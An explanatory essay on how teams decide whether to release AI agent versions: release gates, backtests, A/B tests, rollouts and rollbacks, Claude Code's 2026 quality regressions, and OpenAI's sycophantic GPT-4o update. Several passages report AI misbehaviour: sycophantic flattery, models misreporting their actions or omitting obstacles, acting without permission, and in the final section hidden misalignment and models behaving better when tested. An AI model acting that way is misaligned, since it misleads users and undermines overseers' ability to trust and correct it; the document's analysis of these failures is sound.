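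Reviewing only the versions that a gate holds back would miss bad versions that it promotes. Dropbox engineers check 5 to 10% of the regression suite by hand for every release and trace any disagreement with the automatic scores to its cause.

In Maiorano's first study, the engineering team that triages a hold is also waiting to ship the work being held. These engineers know the system best, but they have an obvious reason to judge the failure unimportant. It would be safer for them to diagnose the problem and for the release owner to decide. The gate may also be optional, as in the follow-up study, where the team could choose whether a failed gate stopped the release process or only produced a report.

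Zeloni and colleagues' gate enforces some checks regardless of its settings. For example, it blocks a version that leaks personal data or a secret, even if someone has configured that check as information only. For all other checks, a team should decide in advance who can overrule the gate and require a written reason. Teams building conventional software need this too, but less often, because a failed test in ordinary code usually means the program is broken. With an agent, the person asking for an override can always say that the failure was bad luck, and will sometimes be right. Running more trials can often show whether it was.

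### Moving the bar

When a version fails a gate, the team sometimes loosens the threshold. This can be reasonable, since the first threshold was often a guess. But if the team does this every time a version fails, the gate never blocks a release.

The limit on response time in Maiorano's studies is an example of a release threshold that was later relaxed. The first study set it at 15 seconds because internal users consistently gave up when they had to wait longer. As the test bank grew, responses slowed, and the last five runs took between 13.8 and 14.6 seconds. The follow-up study used a limit of 25 seconds, which Maiorano attributes to the growth of the test bank. That growth explains why responses slowed, but not why users would now be willing to wait 25 seconds. If the new questions resemble what customers will ask, customers will have to wait for the answers too.

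*AI agent release criteria*, a guide from Rasa, which sells software for building agents, advises teams to set their criteria before they see any results. If a team changes a threshold after a failure, the guide treats the change as a new product decision that belongs in the release record. The record should also list the versions of the agent and the tests, the raw counts, the failed examples, any exclusions, and who can pause the release and on what signal.

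Excluding a failure can have the same effect as lowering the pass threshold. In a hypothetical example from Rasa's guide, a travel assistant completes 45 of 50 tasks. It times out on two, cites the wrong policy in two, and fails to establish the customer's identity in one. Calling that last case out of scope would raise the score to 45 out of 49. Rasa would allow this only if the team also disables that workflow in the product so that customers can't reach it.

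## Live tests, gradual rollout and rollback

Passing a release gate shows that a version does well on tasks the team chose, but not how customers will react to it. Fin therefore puts every change to its agent, from a one-line prompt edit to a new model, through three stages. It replays past conversations through the new version (a *backtest*), compares the new version with the current one on randomly chosen live users (an *A/B test*), and then rolls it out gradually.

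### Backtests on past conversations

For a backtest, Fin runs a few thousand past customer conversations through both the current version and the candidate, with identical inputs. Staff can then read the two answers to each customer side by side. Real conversations include requests that nobody would have thought to write a task for. Because no customer sees the new answers, the team loses only an afternoon if the idea is terrible.

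Fin says that any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the change. That is true on average but not for a single conversation, because an agent can answer the same question differently each time. A team can measure this variation by replaying the same conversations twice with the current version.

Backtests need fewer conversations than live tests because they are paired, meaning both versions are tested on the same conversations. If the two versions get different verdicts on 10% of conversations, 3,000 conversations are enough, by Miller's formula, to detect a change of about 1.6 points. A live test has different customers in each group, so it would need about 22,000 conversations in total to detect the same change in a success rate near 76%.

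A backtest replays recorded conversations, so it can't show how customers would respond to the new agent. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for an email address, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits the conversation. Engineers also have to block or simulate every tool that changes something, so that the agent doesn't issue real refunds during the replay.

### A/B tests with real customers

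In an A/B test, some live traffic goes to the new version and the rest stays on the old one. Fin calls this the gold standard, because random assignment means any difference comes from the change or chance. Fin's main measure is the resolution rate, the share of the agent's conversations that it resolves. A resolution is "hard" if the customer confirms it and "soft" if Fin infers it because no human was needed afterwards.

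Fin values hard resolutions more and tries never to reduce them. This makes sense because a customer who gives up in frustration may also not ask for a human. A hard resolution can still be wrong, for instance when a customer thanks the agent for a refund that doesn't exist. Fin also looks at customer satisfaction, negative feedback, hallucinations, how well the agent followed each business's instructions, speed and cost.

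The team chooses one primary measure and calculates the sample size before the test starts. The table shows roughly how many conversations a test needs, across both groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a change from a 76% resolution rate. The last column is for a stricter significance level. Fin uses a level stricter than 5% but doesn't say what it is.

| Change to detect | At the usual 5% level | At a 1% level |
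|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,300 | 3,400 |
| 2 points | 14,300 | 21,300 |
| 1 point | 57,300 | 85,200 |
| 0.5 points | 229,000 | 341,000 |

A company with 1,000 support conversations a week would need 14 weeks to detect a 2-point change at the 5% significance level. By then the model or the product may have changed, so small teams have to rely more on backtests and on reading transcripts.

Fixing the sample size in advance also stops people from ending the test when the result happens to look good. If a team checks the result daily for two weeks and stops as soon as it looks significant, the chance of a false result rises from 5% to more than 20%. Choosing the measure afterwards is just as risky, because with ten independent measures and no real change, at least one will look significant 40% of the time. Fin uses the stricter level because it runs experiments continuously. At the 5% level,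 two or three of every 100 changes that do nothing would look like improvements.

The Fin team runs its tests in whole weeks because customers behave differently on Mondays and Saturdays, but it can apparently move faster. According to OpenAI, the team tested GPT-4.1 on past support conversations, had results within 48 hours and finished the move from GPT-4 in days, with live A/B tests as part of the process. That leaves little time for a live test, although a large improvement takes fewer conversations to detect. OpenAI sells the model, so it had an interest in telling this story.

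### From 0% of users to everyone

A change may first run "dark", at 0% of users. The new version runs on live traffic but nobody sees its answers, and Fin checks for errors and slow responses. This can reveal problems that a backtest can't, such as a tool that slows down on a busy morning. As in a backtest, the agent can't take real actions, so a dark run may miss faults in the refund step.

Next, the team releases the version to 1% of users, then to more, with health checks at each step. This practice, called a canary release, comes from ordinary software and works best for the faults found there. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, so the new version gets 100 of them at the 1% step. If it crashes in a fifth of its conversations, engineers will see about 20 crashes on the first day. If it lowers the resolution rate from 76% to 73%, they will need more than two weeks at 1%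 to detect the drop reliably. The 1% step therefore protects customers from crashes, but the team has to measure quality in the A/B test, which uses far more traffic.

Long tasks complicate a rollout because an agent may be halfway through an hour's work when a new version is deployed. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering practices, describes "rainbow deployments", in which both versions keep running while traffic moves gradually to the new one, so that agents can finish the tasks they have started.

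After release, Fin's team monitors the usual web service metrics (speed, traffic, errors and load) along with its business measures. AI judges score samples of live conversations, and people continue to read them. Any new kind of failure they find becomes a case in the next backtest. Only this stage can detect problems that didn't exist during testing, such as questions about a product launched since then.

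Fin reports that its agent's resolution rate has risen from about 30% at launch in early 2023 to 76% now, while customer satisfaction has risen from 57% to 75%. The rise in satisfaction is some evidence that the agent isn't just making it harder to reach a human. Fin attributes the gains to many small improvements, each confirmed by an A/B test. But the underlying models also improved enormously over those years, so a competitor with a looser process might have gained a lot too. The A/B tests measure the effect of individual changes, not how much the testing process itself contributed. Fin now sells the same process to the businesses that use its agent, which gives it another reason to present it well.

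### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gotten worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Intended benefit | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | 15 |
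| Limit on the length of replies | Less wordy answers | April 16 to April 20 | 4 |

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes *effort* as a setting for how much work the agent does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic set effort to high for the model Opus 4.6 in February, and some users then found that the agent thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer. The team made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box.

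So the tests had detected the loss but couldn't show how much users would mind it, and the team judged it acceptable. In early April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was still defending the decision on the forum Hacker News. Posting as bcherny, he said the team had evaluated the change carefully and found medium effort to be a "sweet spot" for most users.

When users said that the agent seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. That doesn't show that they were satisfied, though a team could easily read it that way. One user who replied to Cherny hadn't known about the new default until he noticed the poor output, and he spent perhaps a day fixing it. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, after more customers had complained. Its account doesn't mention a live comparison of the two defaults, which might have revealed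 the problem earlier, for example by showing how often people had to ask for the same fix twice.

### A bug that tests and staff both missed

The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for over an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning on every turn. Nobody had decided to accept a loss of quality in this case. Human and automated reviewers missed the bug and approved the code.

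The problem got worse as a session continued. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning from its current turn and continued without a record of why it was doing the task that way. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. The repeated clearing prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, so each request took more computation.

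Two unrelated changes hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One was an experiment that ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the agent displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public version.

Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, used them routinely. He had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. One user doesn't show how common this was, but Anthropic could have checked its usage records before deciding how thoroughly to test the change.

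Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but it missed the bug with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, though the engineers already knew that the change was faulty. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

### A length limit that looked harmless

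The third change was the prompt instruction limiting the length of replies. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, and released it on the same day as that model. Tests before release had shown no regression, but broader tests later revealed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, so the instruction had also harmed users who stayed on the older model.

Releasing the instruction together with a new model made complaints harder to interpret, since users could have blamed either one for results they disliked. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing each change alone might have missed the harm.

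Other parts of the prompt may still have encouraged brevity after the instruction was removed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who said that similar instructions remained after April 20. He wrote a script to counteract them and reported better output. InfoQ treats this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the script addressed five problems at once and he had no comparison group.

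### How users' reports led to the causes

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. The company says users made the diagnosis possible by sending in sessions through the feedback command or posting examples that others could reproduce.

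One exchange shows why specific reports were useful. Cherny read five transcripts that a user had submitted and saw that every request had used high effort, so the new default couldn't be the cause. The agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, and was right in the turns where it reasoned at length. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's later account doesn't list that feature among the three causes, so either his suspicion was wrong or the account is incomplete.

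Users also did their own analyses. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. She also found shallower reasoning, but this finding is less certain than the first because a display setting had removed the reasoning from saved transcripts. Cherny warned that this could make the model appear to have thought less than it did.

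Anthropic was late to explain the problems publicly. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company pointed to a March 6 post on how to change the effort setting. The story ran on April 16, six days after Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug. In *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), LeadDev argues that developers need a signal during an incident, since many had assumed the fault was their own. LeadDev also says that Anthropic "silently" degraded the product for seven weeks. The word is accurate for two of the three changes, but not for the effort change, which Anthropic announced.

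### What Anthropic promised, and what happened next

Besides broader tests for prompt changes and more staff on the public version, Anthropic promised several new controls:

- a waiting period, a broader set of tests and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less intelligent
- continued tests of what each line of the prompt does, and better tools for reviewing prompt changes
- restricting instructions written for one model to that model
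- more of the surrounding code for its automated reviewer to read
- an account on X to explain product decisions

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

Broader tests would probably have caught the problem with the length limit, since they caught it later. It is less certain that having more staff use the public version would have caught the reasoning bug, because engineers missed it while testing that version. More testing of the effort change would have confirmed what the team already knew, that medium effort was slightly worse. A gradual rollout would have helped only if the team had also compared results for users with and without the change.

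Some of these promises had become routine by July 2026, when Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team. Each model has its own prompt, and a named owner must approve every prompt change. Code changes that caused incidents go into a test set for the automated reviewer, so the team would notice if a later version started missing them. The team also turns complaints into tests, such as one that checks whether the agent stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. When Willison asked whether they could be sure a prompt edit improved the product, the answer was "We don't have complete confidence".

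The prompt edits have also become larger. That month Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's prompt for its more advanced models, which suggests that the team still trusted its tests.

None of this shows that harmful changes have become rarer, which would require counting them before and after April. Maier (2026) writes in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that users were still complaining in July, saying within a week of Opus 5's release that it rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Those complaints concern a new model rather than a change to the software around it, so they aren't evidence that the April controls failed. Maier argues more broadly that nobody outside the company can check its quality claims, and that applies to whether the controls worked too.

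### Why a drop in quality is hard to detect

Anthropic finds ordinary failures quickly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Opus 5* (2026) records an incident that the company announced at 09:17 on July 26 and closed at 10:44. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a November incident in which engineers deployed a fix six minutes after the first notice. The errors may have begun somewhat before the notices, but the reasoning bug lasted 15 days, about 250 times as long as the July incident.

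An agent that forgets things doesn't return an error code the way a failed request does. In an earlier incident with both kinds of symptom, an August 2025 update to Anthropic's serving software gave some Opus 4.1 users malformed responses and others less intelligent ones. Willison recorded that the problem lasted 56.5 hours before Anthropic rolled back the update.

Regular test runs can catch problems that produce no error code, but detecting small drops takes many tasks. MarginLab, an outside group, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's score has to move by about 13.8 points to count as significant, and the threshold is still 2.3 points with four weeks of results, or 1,400 tasks. The length limit was in force for four days, or 200 tasks. The threshold over that period would have been about 7 points, so a tracker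 of this size could not have reliably detected a 3-point drop.

A fault that affects only some sessions is even harder to see in an overall score. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after an idle hour, and a bug lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 1 point, and a live test would need about 50,000 sessions to detect that. If the team looked only at resumed sessions, about 160 of them would be enough.

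The team should choose the group before the test, based on what the change affects, to avoid being misled by chance. This was easy for the reasoning bug because the change applied only to sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores the previous version along with its faults. When Anthropic went back to high effort, users also got back the longer waits that had prompted the original change. Rolling back ordinary software also undoes whatever the release improved, but the decision is usually easy because the new version is plainly broken. When an agent has become faster but slightly worse, people may disagree about whether to roll back.

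A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a faulty version refunded the wrong orders, the money is gone, and if it told customers to expect a refund, they will still expect one after the rollback. Engineers keep backups in case ordinary software corrupts a database, but a backup can't reverse the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

Mistakes can spread further when no one is watching the agent. InfoQ quotes a user who said that a person working with the agent can notice a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the drop stays hidden until several tasks later. By then other work may depend on the bad code, and restoring the old agent won't fix either.

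Gradual rollout limits this kind of harm better than rollback does. If a support agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and a new version gets 2% of them wrong, it will make 60 wrong refunds in three days at full traffic, but only 3 at 5% of traffic. Early in the rollout, a team can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse.

Some repair work will remain after a rollback, and it is much easier if the software has recorded which version took each action. The team can then list every refund the faulty version issued and replay those conversations through the restored one. Where the two versions' actions differ, a person checks the case and contacts the customer if necessary. If both versions were running side by side, any task still in progress on the faulty version will finish on it unless someone stops it.

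## Deciding when the measurements and the testers disagree

Few changes to an agent improve everything, so most release decisions involve giving something up. A support agent can resolve more conversations by making human staff harder to reach, but Fin points out that this makes customers less satisfied. An agent that thinks for longer gives better answers, but each answer takes more time and costs more.

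### Putting a price on errors

If the team can price every gain and loss, it can add them up. Suppose a new version of a refund agent would save a furniture shop $10,000 a month in support costs but make 50 more wrong refunds a month at $300 each. The wrong refunds would cost $15,000, so the shop would lose $5,000 a month. It would break even if each wrong refund cost $200.

The number of wrong refunds is an estimate. If tests show only that the increase is between 20 and 80 a month, the result could be anything from a gain of $4,000 to a loss of $14,000. In that case, the team should run more refund tasks before deciding. It could also release the new version but have staff approve its refunds, if that costs less than the mistakes.

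Some harms are hard to put a dollar value on. Suppose the new version also shows one customer another's address about once a month. If the team values each leak at $500, it barely changes the total, but at $100,000 it outweighs everything else. Nobody knows the right figure, and people who want to ship have a reason to choose a low one. Most of the harm also falls on the customer, who has no say in the decision. Teams therefore set fixed limits on harms like this, much as a gate can block a release for any policy violation, whatever the total score.

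Testing can't confirm that an agent meets a limit of zero failures. If an agent has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a leak show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. For very rare harms, it's better to remove the agent's access to other customers' records than to rely on tests.

### Fin's two standing rules

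Fin's two rules are also fixed limits. They forbid knowingly shipping a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases hallucinations. The rule on hallucinations is needed because a conversation in which the agent falsely promises a refund can still count as resolved.

The word "knowingly" means the rule allows small losses that nobody detects. Suppose an A/B test shows a gain of 0.4 points in resolution rate, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +1.6. The rule allows the release because nobody knows of a drop, but the true effect could be a loss. A team that ships 20 changes, each losing an undetectable 0.2 points, will be 4 points worse off without breaking the rule. It could guard against this by occasionally testing the current version against one from six months earlier.

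Some changes improved Fin's resolution rate, but Fin held them back because of problems such as worse handoffs. Resolution rate can't detect a bad handoff, because a conversation that needs a human counts as unresolved however well the agent passes it on. Panels of AI judges found the problems, so the conflict was between two measurements rather than between the data and someone's hunch. Fin gives no figures for the changes, so the number of resolutions it gave up is unknown.

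A fixed limit can also make a team look for a version that avoids the trade-off. After blocking its 2024 release, Fin shipped a version that did better on both measures. Teams won't always be able to find such a version, and Fin's customers had to wait two months for the improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. GPT-4o is a chat model, not an agent, but the decision to release the update is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current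 and former OpenAI employees.

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off.

| Evidence | What it showed | What it left out |
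|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Whether the answers were good for them |
| Expert testers | HH felt slightly off | How often it misbehaved, and how badly |

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a warning that a model seems "slightly off" is easier to overrule than a warning about a fault that OpenAI's models are meant to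 avoid under its published guidelines.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

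The company could also have waited a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one of its own. Even a crude test might have been enough. Suppose the team had given both versions 50 plainly bad business ideas, and the old version had praised 20% of them and HH had praised 50%. That gap would be more than three standard errors, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

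The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test's measures included the same kind of rating. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to score well on such a measure, even if it wins that approval through flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, pointed to the instructions the update launched with, while Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company had incorporated user feedback with too little nuance. The company was still working out the cause after launch, so expecting testers to explain the fault beforehand would have been unreasonable.

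The rollback also involved a trade-off. It restored GG, a late-March version that was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably doesn't account for most of these cases.

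### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch and report back directly.

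OpenAI now measures more of the behaviour that its testers could only sense in 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced baseline tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI reports there that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. The company did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it published a full safety report on a routine October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception.

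In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but did worse on two aspects of alignment. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

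The decision fits the part of the 2025 promise that made deception a reason to block a launch. But the researchers' concerns and the test results agreed, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if researchers had concerns but the test results were good. The company had other reasons to be careful. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. It isn't clear whether the 2025 promise influenced the decision.

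OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So within two months OpenAI held back a model that had become less honest about its actions and released this one, even though its reports had also become less candid. The decline in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much smaller, but the 2025 promise sets no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models.

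Impressions and measurements conflicted again after this launch. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback was negative. The article isn't a survey, and annoyed people may be more likely to post. But on a professional-work benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the model's alignment score was four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. When Altman announced the models, he said OpenAI had more work to do to make them nice to use. So the company knew of a personality problem and launched anyway. This didn't break its promise, which was only to consider such problems when deciding whether to launch.

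### How much weight impressions deserve

A test suite covers only the failures its designers foresaw or had already seen, but someone who uses an agent for an afternoon may find others. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

Giving testers a veto also has drawbacks. An engineer can't work out what to fix from "it feels off", and the agent may behave perfectly the next time. Expert testers are also few, and they may want different things from an agent than its users do. Some of OpenAI's testers objected to a change in tone. If every such objection had blocked a release, the company might have shipped very little.

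The GPT-4o update also doesn't show how often testers are right. People remember it because it went wrong, and nobody writes a post-mortem when testers object but users turn out to be happy. To judge the testers, a team needs their whole record, such as this invented one for 60 releases.

| | Testers objected | Testers didn't object |
|---|---|---|
| Release went badly | 4 | 1 |
| Release went well | 11 | 44 |

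These testers are useful, because 27% of the releases they objected to went badly, compared with 2% of the others. Blocking every release they objected to would have prevented four bad releases and delayed 11 good ones. That is worth doing if a bad release does more than 2.75 times as much harm as delaying a good one. This is clearly true of a version that might give dangerous advice to vulnerable people, but it may not be true of one whose jokes fall flat.

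Pressure from managers and deadlines makes a vague objection easier to dismiss. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April 2025 update, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. That October, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 was colder, he declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who says that a popular version flatters people too much is arguing against that kind of target.

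A well-known launch decision of this sort came before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in the cold because they feared rubber seals would fail. NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since a seal had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The seals failed and all seven people on board died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a review would normally require proof that it was safe.

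The engineers' case was stronger than it looked that night. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted every earlier flight, including those without damage, and found seal damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The data already existed, but nobody had assembled it. People remember Challenger because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such worries are justified.

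A dashboard on which every score is green could also discourage reviewers from looking for faults that no score covers. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, suggests this risk. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. A release meeting involves more time and more people, so these results may not apply directly.

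A reasonable compromise is to let a tester's objection delay a release but not cancel it. The delay gives the team time to find out what the tester noticed. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the version should stay on hold until someone has evidence that it is safe.

### Making the judgement checkable

Suppose a tester says that the new version of a refund agent feels "pushy". The scores are good, the launch is on Thursday, and the tester can't say exactly what is wrong.

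It helps to decide before any results come in how a tester's objection can affect the release. For example, a team might let any tester hold a release for three working days by submitting two transcripts and a sentence on what seems wrong. This keeps the tester's seniority out of the decision and limits the time for making a vague objection specific. As with a gate's threshold, someone who dislikes the results can't easily change a rule that was set in advance.

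The team can then check the impression with a blind comparison. Testers read pairs of conversations, one from each version handling the same request, in shuffled order and without knowing which version produced which. If they judge the new version pushier in 62 of 100 pairs, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker if a few testers judged all the pairs, because each person's taste then affects many of the results.

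Blinding doesn't help if the team asks the wrong question. OpenAI's A/B tests included side-by-side comparisons in which users chose the answer they preferred, and a flattering model can win those. A better question for HH would have been which answer was more honest about the plan's weaknesses. For the refund agent, the team might ask testers which conversation made it harder to get cash back.

Reading the pairs may also show what "pushy" means. Perhaps the new version offers store credit before it mentions a cash refund. The team replays 200 refund conversations and finds that the new version does this in 58 of them and the current one in 12. This turns the impression into a measurement that anyone can repeat, and the team can add the check to the regression suite. But the count doesn't show whether the behaviour is a fault, because the shop may want to encourage store credit. The product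 manager has to decide whether this version goes too far.

Testers should write down their views before they talk to each other or see the scores. Otherwise the first or most senior person to speak may influence the rest, and five people who agree may be repeating one opinion. Kohli's formula for panels of AI judges also applies to people. Five testers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent testers. Each tester should give a verdict, a reason and an estimated probability that the team will have to roll the version back within 30 days.

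One named person, the release owner, then decides. In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch" and didn't name anyone. When a group makes the decision, each member can assume that someone else has dealt with the testers' doubts. The owner should not be the person with the most to lose from a delay, although that may be hard to avoid in a small team. Some people want someone outside the company to make the decision for the most capable models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for that decision.

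The owner also writes down the reason for the decision, the strongest evidence against it and what would trigger a rollback. For the GPT-4o update, an honest note would have included that testers were uneasy about the model's manner and that the company had no release test for flattery. Writing this down might have led the owner to ask for that test before launch.

Finally, the team can later score its forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave to a rollback, and o is 1 if the rollback happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a tester gave a 30% chance to a rollback that then happened, that forecast scores 0.49. An owner's forecast of 5% scores 0.90.

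Bad releases are rare, so this takes a long time. Suppose every bad release in the invented record of 60 led to a rollback. Someone who always forecast the average rate of 8% would have a Brier score of 0.076. Someone who forecast 27% when the testers objected and 2% when they didn't would score 0.065, which is only slightly better, even though the objections were much more informative than the average rate. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace it would take 12 years to collect 60 results.

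A team with few releases can learn faster by scoring several smaller predictions per release, such as whether complaints about refunds will rise. Predictions about blocked versions are harder to score because nobody sees how those versions would have performed. The team can at least test the objection directly, or offer the blocked version to volunteers if it is safe enough, and record whether the testers were right.

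## Safety decisions at the companies that build the most capable models

Scoring forecasts only works for events that sometimes happen. The companies that build the most capable models also have to judge harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic or secretly tampering with the training of its successor. They can't estimate the frequency of such events by watching live traffic, and a rollback wouldn't recover a model that thieves had already copied.

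For these risks, the companies write a *safety case*, an argument that the danger is low enough to go ahead, with evidence for each step. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways. Operators there usually have to convince a regulator, while AI companies mostly have to convince their own executives.

### How test results become an argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a safety case about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The argument is roughly as follows:

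- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- If it exists anyway, monitoring and other controls are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic uses test results to support particular claims. It gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each reason alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This would be reasonable if the reasons were independent, but the earlier models and the current tests are both reassuring only if Anthropic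 can recognise misalignment. The same failure to recognise it would weaken both reasons, much as AI judges from different companies can make the same error.

A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, which ordinary software doesn't usually do. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its safety case.

### Who decides at Anthropic

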